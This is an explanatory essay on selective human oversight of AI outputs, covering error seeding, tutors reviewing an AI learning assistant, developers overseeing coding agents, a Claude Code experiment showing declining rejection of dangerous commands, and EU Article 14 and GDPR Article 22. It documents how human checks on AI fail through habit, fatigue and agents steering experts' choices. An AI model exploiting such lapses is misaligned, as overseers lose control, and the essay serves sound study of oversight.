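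Reviewers can also use the hit rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If a reviewer finds 22 real errors and catches 44 per cent of the planted ones, there were probably about 22 / 0.44 = 50 real errors, of which 28 remain. Software engineers have used the same method, called error seeding, to estimate the number of bugs in a program.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of the real errors, the 22 she found imply a total of about 73, with about 51 remaining. Planting obvious errors therefore leads the office to overestimate the share she catches and underestimate how many remain. The office could reduce this problem by planting copies of real errors from earlier audits, but these wouldn't include kinds of error it has never seen.

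Small tests are also imprecise. A tutor who catches 9 of 20 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 45 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 26 to 66 per cent. With 45 out of 100, the interval is 36 to 55 per cent. An office would need many piles to compare two tutors fairly. It should also include some scores it knows to be correct, because a tutor who objects to everything will catch every planted error.

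Planting errors also makes errors more common, so a tutor may do better during the test than she normally would, because of the prevalence effect. If the office wants to rely on the result, it should keep planting errors at the same rate.

### Patterns that no single output reveals

A reviewer can judge every output reasonably and still miss unequal treatment. Suppose the system gives non-native speakers half a point less out of ten than native speakers for equally good answers. Two careful tutors could differ by that much over a single answer, so neither would object to the system's score. A reviewer would notice the pattern only by comparing many scores.

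Suppose the system and an independent marker typically differ by about 1.5 points for other reasons. With 20 students in each group, chance alone could shift the gap between the groups by nearly a point either way, enough to hide a real difference of half a point. With 200 in each group, chance would shift it by only about 0.3 points, so the half-point difference would be noticeable.

Software can easily use all students' scores to compare group averages, but a gap between groups doesn't prove that the system is unfair, because their answers may differ in quality. To find out whether it is, the office has to compare the system's scores with independent marks for the same answers. A random audit provides these marks, and the office can combine results from several terms. The independent markers shouldn't know who wrote the answers, or their own marks may be biased.

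A rule can look harmless in each case and still favour one group. In 2020, the algorithm that standardised English school grades gave more weight to teachers' predictions in small classes. Those predictions tended to be generous, and private schools had more small classes, so their students benefited. A reviewer who checked whether the algorithm had followed its rules for one student would have found nothing wrong.

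Aggregate figures can also show that a system has changed, though small audits are slow to detect it. Suppose an office audits 100 outputs a term and normally finds about 5 errors. A control chart with the usual three-standard-deviation limits would signal a change at 12 or more errors. If the true error rate doubled to 10 per cent, the audit would reach that threshold in only about 30 per cent of terms. The office could also track figures that need no marking, such as the share of zeros for each question, and investigate any sudden change.

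Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in working systems and listed demographic bias and shifts in the data among the things that monitoring should detect. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluate them under realistic conditions. Support for aggregate monitoring therefore comes more from statistical reasoning than from evidence that organisations act on the results.

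### What review costs in a marking trial

The calculations so far assume that the time needed for a check is known. Jisc's trial suggests that checking can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. The trial began in 2025 and involved 38 UK colleges and universities, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Participants used specialised marking tools or general assistants such as ChatGPT, and a person had to oversee any AI marking or feedback on students' work.

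Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the AI's feedback could steer educators' judgement, and that review could shrink to a glance at the work and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc does not blame laziness alone, because institutions adopted AI tools to reduce workload, which makes sense only if staff can trust the outputs to some extent. If staff have to study every piece of work and every comment closely, they may as well do the marking themselves.

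Jisc favours an approach it calls dual marking, in which the educator reads the student's work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. She concentrates on how well the work succeeds overall and on what stands out, while the AI assesses it against the criteria and writes detailed comments. She then reviews the AI's draft feedback, and the AI can use her notes to produce another draft.

This is still per-item review, because she reads everything. It saves time only on the parts she hands over, so it should help most when writing comments takes longer than reading the work. The tutor with 160 short programming answers would save very little, because she has no comments to write and most of her job is reading the answers.

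One of the tools, Graide, reduces the work by suggesting comments that the educator has already given to similar work, without using a large language model. She only has to verify that each suggestion matches her earlier judgement. This is presumably quicker than assessing an unfamiliar argument, but if her earlier judgement was wrong, the tool will suggest the same mistake again.

The trial's published findings are impressions from community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. Jisc gives no figures for review time or for the errors that educators caught, so the trial doesn't provide the numbers needed to apply the inspection rule. Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, told Times Higher Education that the benefit may be richer and more timely feedback rather than saved time. *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), from the software company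 behind Student Voice AI, summarises a later Jisc report as finding the tools most useful for limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes.

Organisations that award qualifications in the UK face the same uncertainty. In research described in FE News' *Digital Assessment*, over 60 per cent of them called AI-assisted marking a priority, but the organisations behind the research still ask where AI increases efficiency once human review and quality assurance are included.

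### When to check everything

Under the inspection rule, checking every output is worthwhile when a check saves more time on average than it takes, which can be true even if the reviewer misses many errors. Suppose half of a system's outputs are wrong, each missed error wastes ten minutes, and the reviewer catches 44 per cent of errors. Each check then saves an average of 2.2 minutes, enough to justify spending one minute on every output. But a system that is wrong so often may not be worth using, especially if people could do the task themselves in little more time.

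Severe harm can justify checking everything even when errors are rare, as in Deming's department store. Course notes from the University of Rhode Island reserve full inspection for parts critical enough to warrant it. Deming's goal was to improve a process until full inspection could stop, but in several of the manufacturing examples Papadakis analysed, it remained necessary indefinitely. A hospital that sends AI-drafted replies to patients may also have to keep checking every reply indefinitely. It should not expect one reviewer to be enough, though, since the doctors in the simulation missed most of the errors. Where a missed error could kill someone, the hospital may need a second reviewer or a rule against using AI for certain messages.

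A check that takes seconds is also worth making on every output. A tutor can quickly see whether a student's points add up to the total, and a program can do it faster. Some outputs are much quicker to verify than to produce. For example, a reviewer can test the solution to an equation by substituting it back in. The reviewer should make sure the quick check covers the errors that matter, because an answer can fit the equation even though the student needed a different equation.

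Selective review isn't worth setting up for a small number of outputs. Before the office can choose which outputs to check, it must find out where the system is weak, and the inspection rule has no term for that work. For a seminar of eight students with four answers each, the tutor would finish sooner by checking all 32 answers.

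## What is selective oversight like to do for months?

An examination office can use an inspection rule to choose which answers a tutor should open, but she still has to open them, week after week, in a job that used to consist of marking. Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight's SMART model of work design, published in 2024, lists five characteristics that make a job good to do over a long period: it is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands.

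Faas and colleagues used this model and what they had heard in the grading workshops to derive twelve considerations for designers of oversight interfaces.

| Characteristic | What the designer should consider | Example for a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | variety in the skills she uses; a contribution she finds meaningful | Her pile mixes exercise types, answer lengths and kinds of mistake. |
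| Mastery | her understanding of the AI; her understanding of her own role; feedback on her progress and impact | When she adjusts the marking scheme, she sees at once how the points shift. |
| Autonomous | choice of when to do things; choice of how to monitor and intervene | She can put a test aside and return to it later. |
| Relational | her relationship to other overseers, to the people affected and to the AI | She can add an encouraging comment to a student's automated feedback. |
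| Tolerable | a manageable load; a clear division of tasks between her and the AI | Figures for each exercise help her decide where to spend her time. |

Faas and colleagues offer these as points to weigh rather than rules, because they can conflict. A tutor who feels close to the students may find her responsibility harder to bear, and one who has too many choices may lose sight of her role. The considerations can also conflict with finding errors. If an AI grader makes most of its mistakes on question 3, a tutor who checks forty answers will find the most errors by taking all forty from question 3, but the work will be very monotonous.

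### A semester of reading chats

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months to see how such work develops over time. The course's 159 students chatted about their weekly exercises with a newly introduced AI learning assistant. Besides teaching tutorials and grading, the tutors had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and write down how it should have behaved.

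From the start, the tutors had to read only some of the conversations. If each of the eight tutors did the minimum for twelve weeks, they read 480 conversations in total. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so if each interaction was one conversation, the tutors would have left about four-fifths unread.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings and took notes without joining in. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and discussed the work in one-hour workshops after six and twelve weeks. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which should have made it easier for tutors to complain.

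The tutors had few complaints about the amount of work or their freedom in doing it. Some found the conversations long and tiring to read, but they considered the load manageable overall. But they disliked the repetition. Six of the eight raised it in the first workshop and all eight in the second, calling the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They mentioned it less and less in the weekly meetings as the semester went on.

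The tutors' main doubt was whether the work changed anything. Seven raised this after six weeks and all eight after twelve. One said the problem was that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not the time it took. Tutors saw their job as helping students, and they couldn't see how commenting on old conversations did that. They felt quite differently about comments they expected to have an effect. One described giving feedback on the assistant's bad behaviour as "a dopamine hit".

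The tutors' doubt was justified for most of the semester. None of their feedback reached the assistant in the first eight weeks, because the lecturer wanted to be sure of its quality before it changed what students saw. The researchers updated the assistant only once, in week 9, when they turned recurring themes in the feedback into new instructions, mainly to keep explanations of context short and give less away in hints. The tutors therefore had almost no causal power, as Sterz and colleagues use the term.

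This complicates what the study can show about selective review. Reviewing only a few chosen conversations kept the load tolerable but did not make the work meaningful. But five conversations a week would probably be tolerable however they were chosen, and the study had no comparison group that had to read everything or whose feedback took effect immediately. A tutor who corrects an undeserved fail on Monday and sees the student pass on Tuesday might find selective review much more rewarding.

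### Nobody had said what counted as an error

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. The assistant was supposed to help without giving away the solution, and each tutor had to decide how much help was too much. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Others felt they were only giving an opinion and asked for guidance so that everyone would judge the same way.

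Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this problem. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss the disagreements, but somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until someone does, the standard depends on which tutor opens the conversation, and nobody can calculate a hit rate.

Several tutors valued what the task taught them, such as how language models work or how to explain things better to their own students. This learning made the work more rewarding without any change to the assistant. But Faas and colleagues see a risk in designing the task to teach tutors, because a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like becomes a less independent judge of its explanations.

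### Six changes in week 9

After the first workshop, the researchers designed five new interface features. They introduced these in week 9, together with the change to the assistant's behaviour.

| Change | What tutors could do | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | choose conversations by criteria such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control it gave them. |
| Peer sharing | post a conversation with a comment for all tutors to see | It created a sense of community. |
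| Feedback inbox | read comments on the feedback they had written | Tutors liked it but wanted comments more often. |
| Changed assistant | see the assistant follow instructions based on their feedback | Tutors welcomed it, but one revision didn't settle their doubts. |
| Save for later | set a conversation aside | They discussed it little; one used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues. |
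| Student messaging | send a message to the student concerned | It brought little contact; some used it to address particular mistakes more directly. |

The filter and peer sharing helped most. The filter let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating, though they still called the work repetitive. Some wanted to group similar conversations so that they could comment once on a mistake the assistant kept making. Grouping would also show whoever maintains the assistant how often each mistake occurs.

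The peer-sharing page met an existing need, as tutors had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels. One tutor used the page for "any funny thing or any crazy thing", similar to the "Board of Shame" that one workshop group had imagined.

Messaging students contributed less to the tutors' sense of connection, probably because the students were anonymous and couldn't reply. Closer contact would also take away some of the students' privacy. The two least discussed features may also have had too little time to prove useful, because tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks.

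### Where ratings and discussions disagreed

The tutors' questionnaire ratings sometimes differed from what they said in discussion. In discussion, they described the oversight task as duller than the rest of their job, but they rated the two about equally stimulating. After the changes, they praised the new sense of community, yet all but one rated the task as relational as before or less so. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other, but in discussion all eight still doubted that their feedback mattered.

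Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing. The wording of the questions may more simply explain some of the differences. The stimulation questions were about whether the task required a lot of thinking, varied skills and solving problems without an obvious answer. Judging whether a hint gives too much away may require all three and still become tedious with repetition. One of the two relationship questions was about whether the results affected other people's lives, which sharing funny conversations with colleagues would not change.

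The mastery questions were about whether tutors had clear goals and received information about their performance. The feedback inbox provided some of this information, so their ratings could rise even though they saw no effect on students. An organisation that relied on such ratings might conclude that it had solved the problem its overseers complained about most. With only eight tutors, though, one or two people can change the pattern, and other end-of-semester pressures may explain why tolerability ratings fell.

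### How developers oversee coding agents

The tutors were assigned their oversight work, whereas software developers who use coding agents have largely had to invent theirs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. All used agents for their work at least once a week, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. They described four forms of oversight:

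- Control in advance means setting limits before the agent gets any task, for example by listing things it may never delete.
- Co-planning means agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces that are easy to test.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- Review afterwards means checking and correcting what the agent has produced.

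The researchers asked what developers do before, during and after the agent's work, which partly explains this division. Still, the first two forms are easy to overlook if oversight only means checking outputs. Developers put effort into plans because mistakes are easier to fix there than in finished code. They rarely watched the agent in real time, perhaps because they gave it tasks small enough to finish quickly.

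How much the developers reviewed depended on how serious an error would be. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. This selective review resembles checking borderline cases in grading, although each developer chose their own rule.

When they did review, developers took four shortcuts. They judged the code by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They treated code as correct if it passed its tests. They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd. And they trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the speed and volume of the agents' work, and conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

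Some of these shortcuts are more sensible than others. Passing a good test is better evidence than a tired person's impression of the code, but a test checks only what someone thought of testing. If the agent also wrote the test, the code and the test may contain the same misunderstanding of the requirement. Trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well is riskier than relying on tests, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

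Developers can see the effect of their oversight sooner than the tutors could, because they find out during the next task whether a rule they added to the agent's instructions helps. But several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and they disliked having to reread the code after every correction in case the agent had changed something else. They also found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it. The interviews did not measure how satisfying the work was or how many faults got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Agents have also taken on longer tasks since then, and a quick look at the end may no longer be enough for those.

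### Approving by habit

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, so their users review one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless and people should approve them, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also published it to justify replacing the requests with automatic checks by default.

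The company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent without knowing what was being measured, according to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, an article in the Japanese trade press. At some point, one of the permission requests contained a plainly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

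The testers worked in a separate environment, where they presumably had less to lose than on their own computers, so the rate in ordinary use may be higher. The separate environment would not explain why the rate fell during the session. Habit, fatigue and the rarity of dangerous commands could each have contributed, but the figures don't show which did.

ITmedia also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action. People may think harder about a plan because it gives them something to decide. But they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they find more errors. The agent may also strongly influence their decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), each agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the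 50 professional analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

People also seem to oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agent and models. As reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

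Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call monitoring. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike working this way quit before becoming experienced. The figures also can't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

### A year of approving treatment plans

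Approving a machine's work over a long period may also affect experts' own skills. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had introduced an AI system for planning radiation treatment. The system drafts a plan for how much radiation reaches the tumour and the organs around it, and specialists review and adjust the draft. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

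By the hospital's measures, staff finished plans 15 per cent faster with the system, and the plans were slightly better. But after a few months some specialists became uneasy. One planner who used to draw up three or four alternatives by hand now often stopped at one or two because the system's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", meaning that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan.

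By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the system, and they took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal and had no measured baseline, so it supports the planners' impression but doesn't show how much skill they had lost. Staff also worried about the future of their profession and feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers".

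These specialists reviewed every plan, so their experience doesn't show whether selective review would help or harm their skills. A tutor who marks twenty selected answers properly gets more practice than one who glances at 160 scores, but less than one who marks every answer. If she only ever sees one kind of answer, she may get worse at judging the others.

Some staff found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the system. Another started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the system's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet kept people in practice and made them form an opinion before they saw the system's answer, which protects against anchoring.

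The researchers added a display that showed who had changed earlier plans, when, how and why. Specialists said that seeing colleagues overrule the system helped them recognise where it tended to fail and made them less inclined to accept its suggestions. It also reassured them that the system still needed people. One said it was "a treat" to watch the AI make a mistake and even better to see a colleague fix it.

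In both this study and the tutors' study, people valued seeing their colleagues' work. In the hospital, seeing this work may also have helped them find errors, because a record of past corrections shows where the system is weak. But Ehsan and colleagues rely on what staff told them about the display. They had no comparison group without it and didn't count how many faulty plans the specialists caught before and after.

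### When the pile keeps growing

Even good work becomes intolerable if there is too much of it. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang) describes what happens when an organisation produces documents with AI faster than its experts can review them. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it. Reviewers used to do about 20 per cent of the work on a draft and now do more than 80 per cent.

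If a report takes half an hour to generate and four hours to review, one person generating reports can keep eight reviewers busy. Tate and Yang say that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go" and pass work they haven't properly checked. This is also selective review, but the work that goes unread is whatever arrives after the reviewer runs out of time. An organisation that chose in advance what to leave unchecked would take less risk for the same hours of review, and the reviewer would not have to pretend she had read everything.

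Tate and Yang report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among experts in the organisations they spoke with. When experienced reviewers leave, less experienced colleagues may replace them and approve AI-generated work more readily. Their comment piece is based on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it describes pressures that the tutors, who had five conversations a week, didn't face.

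### Do satisfied overseers find more errors?

Research on other jobs links good work design to better performance, but nobody has yet shown this link for AI oversight. The studies of tutors, developers and hospital staff recorded what people did and felt but didn't measure the share of errors they caught. The experiment with dangerous commands measured what people caught, but the published results don't relate this to how they felt about the work.

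In some shorter experiments, however, people disliked tools that seemed to help them catch errors, such as the designs by Buçinca and her colleagues and the highlights shown to translators.

The conversation filter, the tutors' favourite feature, may have led them away from errors. It let them pick the exchanges they found most interesting, and nobody checked whether those contained more mistakes than the rest. If a student gets a wrong explanation, believes it and logs off, the conversation is short and dull, and a tutor looking for something stimulating would probably skip it.

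## Must every output be checked for someone to be responsible?

If an examination office checks only some marks, its selection rule may find more errors per hour than checking them all would. A student who fails because of a wrong mark that nobody checked still has a complaint, however well the rule works. She wanted a person to judge her work, and the office decided in advance that nobody would. A tutor who checked every answer might also have missed the mistake, but somebody would have looked at her work.

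*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives two arguments that support her complaint. The first is that a human overseer can be liable for a wrong decision, compensate people for it and be deterred by the prospect of having to, whereas an AI system can't because it has no legal personality. The second is that a human can take individual circumstances into account. In the paper's example, a teacher notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to the student and learns of a learning disability or of siblings who need care. The teacher can then offer a later deadline or a different kind of assessment.

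Together, these points make a strong argument for per-item review. A decision that can change someone's life should come from a person who has considered that case, could have decided otherwise and can explain the result. The argument doesn't require the person to be more accurate than the system, so experiments showing that reviewers miss errors don't refute it.

It does require the person to really consider the case, and a tutor with seven and a half seconds per answer can't. The teacher in the example learned about the siblings from a conversation, not from checking a score. A tutor can't learn about a student's home life from an anonymous answer about even numbers, however carefully they read it. A procedure that lets students explain their circumstances would help them more than a second look at all 160 answers.

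A person can be responsible for a decision without having looked at it. Long before AI, professors were responsible for marks they had never checked, because tutors did the marking. Defenders of checking every output can rightly reply that a tutor had read each answer. The professor's responsibility for a mark also doesn't show that the student got the judgement she was owed.

Gaube and colleagues want organisations to assign oversight tasks and responsibilities explicitly. The office could name whoever chose the selection rule as responsible for the answers nobody reads. That person has more control over the errors the rule lets through than a tutor who signs for all the answers does.

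### Blame without control

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known critique of mandatory oversight, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can defend a system by saying that an employee makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that employee is blamed instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it.

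Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then examine the justification and the evidence. Sterz and colleagues find the research more mixed than Green's critique suggests, since operators have caught automated errors in some settings. But they also note the irony that organisations often introduce AI to overcome human imperfections and then appoint those same humans to supervise it.

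Green's objection also applies to selective review. An office could cite its review of twenty uncertain answers as proof of human control just as easily as it could cite a signature approving every answer. Under his proposal, the office would first have to measure how many errors the selective review catches.

### Denials signed in batches

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to pick out claims for tests and treatments it didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then allegedly signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the internal records ProPublica cited, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

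Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients in California sued in July 2023, arguing that the company owed them a proper review by a doctor. In 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed because they were adequately stated, which did not require the patients to prove them.

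If ProPublica's account is right, doctors signed every denial but used their judgement on hardly any of them. A rule that merely required a human to approve each denial would therefore have changed nothing. More patients would have had a real review if doctors had properly read one denial in fifty.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include certain systems used in education, employment and credit assessment. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

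- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

None of this obliges anyone to review each output. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room for checking some outputs more than others. But the overseer must be able to override the system in any particular situation, so a mark that nobody has checked must remain open to correction. A rule that selected some marks for checking and made the rest final immediately would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

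The special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, supports this reading, because the legislators wrote a check of every output into the text where they wanted one. Under this rule, the organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the double check as disproportionate.

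Requiring two confirmations blocks more false matches, though not all of them, and also blocks more correct ones. If two verifiers had the same error rates as the EduPanel experts and erred independently, they would still confirm 31 per cent of false matches and would block 19 per cent of correct ones. That may be a sensible trade-off when a false match can lead to an arrest.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including education. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

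### Awareness of a bias that is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between the duty it creates and the causes of automation bias. The Act explicitly requires only the provider, who builds the system, to enable awareness of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system controls workload, training and time. For example, a software company can warn tutors about over-reliance, but their professor may still give them only twenty minutes for the work.

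The Act separately requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should cover automation bias too. They also argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. One wrong approval is weak evidence, since a tutor may have misread the answer or the marking scheme. Showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine what overseers were told about the bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

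A court also has to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a hiring system's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to that threshold. If people can't agree that the output was an error, they can't show that bias made the overseer miss it.

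Planted errors would provide some of the missing evidence by showing that a tutor misses errors. They would not show that automation bias is the cause, since the Greek teachers also missed errors in work attributed to a colleague. A claimant would find it easier to show that the oversight was ineffective than to show what the overseer was thinking.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act names over-reliance but not the opposite mistake of rejecting good outputs, which may encourage providers to design systems that lead overseers to object too often. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and other relevant biases. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement by experiment as a possible gold standard, but doubt that regulators would impose the cost.

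### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals more directly with single decisions, and it already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

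To take a decision outside Article 22, a person must do more than sign it. The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automated result without influencing it doesn't count. By this standard, a tutor isn't meaningfully involved if they see only the scores or have no time to read the answers.

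The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only calculated a score, and a bank decided on the loan, but a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The court treated the score as an automated decision because the bank relied so heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the person responsible has real power to decide. It is less certain how far the ruling applies beyond credit scores. Tutors who rarely change an AI grader's marks because it is usually right are acting much like the bank, but a tutor who has read the answers has looked at the work behind the mark, and the bank apparently made no comparable check.

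The GDPR protects people from certain decisions, not from individual outputs. A fail that ends someone's degree is probably a significant effect, but a half-point that changes nobody's result hardly is. The test with 160 answers therefore involves at most 40 decisions that matter, one per student. If eight students fail, a tutor who wants to make those decisions herself has to read their 32 answers, which takes about half an hour at a minute each. That is more time than the professor allowed, but far less than marking all 160 answers would take.

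Human intervention on request is a kind of selective review in which the affected people choose the cases. It finds errors that no confidence score would flag, and it gives students the chance to explain themselves, which Corrêa and colleagues value. But many people never ask for it. ProPublica reported an internal Cigna estimate that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal a denial.

Article 22 may also change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that the European Commission wants to replace the current general ban with looser rules. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed signs that the member states had dropped this change.

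A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the right but would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

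### Which selective rules fit

The table shows how both articles would apply to the exam, assuming that the grader counts as high-risk and that passing or failing significantly affects students. The entries are interpretations of the texts rather than rulings.

| What the tutor does | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all answers by failing students and a random sample of the rest | Seems compatible if she can change any mark | The fails are human decisions; unread passes may need an exception |
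| Reads only borderline or uncertain cases | Doubtful unless someone also watches for unexpected errors in the rest | Results she hasn't considered need an exception |
| Audits a random sample after the results are out | Useful for monitoring, but too little unless staff can still stop the system and reverse results | Nearly all results are automated and need an exception |
| Signs the whole pile without reading it | Falls short of effective oversight | The results remain automated despite the signature |

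Article 22 may cover passing grades given without anyone reading the work, because it isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, although students who pass will seldom invoke it. It is also uncertain whether a university could rely on the exceptions. Students who would lose their place if they refused automated grading can hardly consent freely, so the university would probably need a law that authorises it or a convincing argument that its contract with students makes it necessary.

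It is also unclear how much of a file a person must read before the decision counts as hers. A tutor who reads the one answer that decides between pass and fail, and accepts the system's scores for the other three, has exercised some judgement. Whether that is enough may depend on how often she disagrees with the system. This is an odd test, because she would have little reason to disagree with a very accurate system.

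It can also matter whether the human or the AI assesses the work first. The AI Act exempts from its high-risk rules some systems that only compare completed human assessments with earlier patterns, as long as they don't replace or influence those assessments without proper human review. A tool that flags discrepancies after tutors have marked everything might therefore be exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a tool anyway, and that its provider decides whether the exemption applies, with no regulator checking first.
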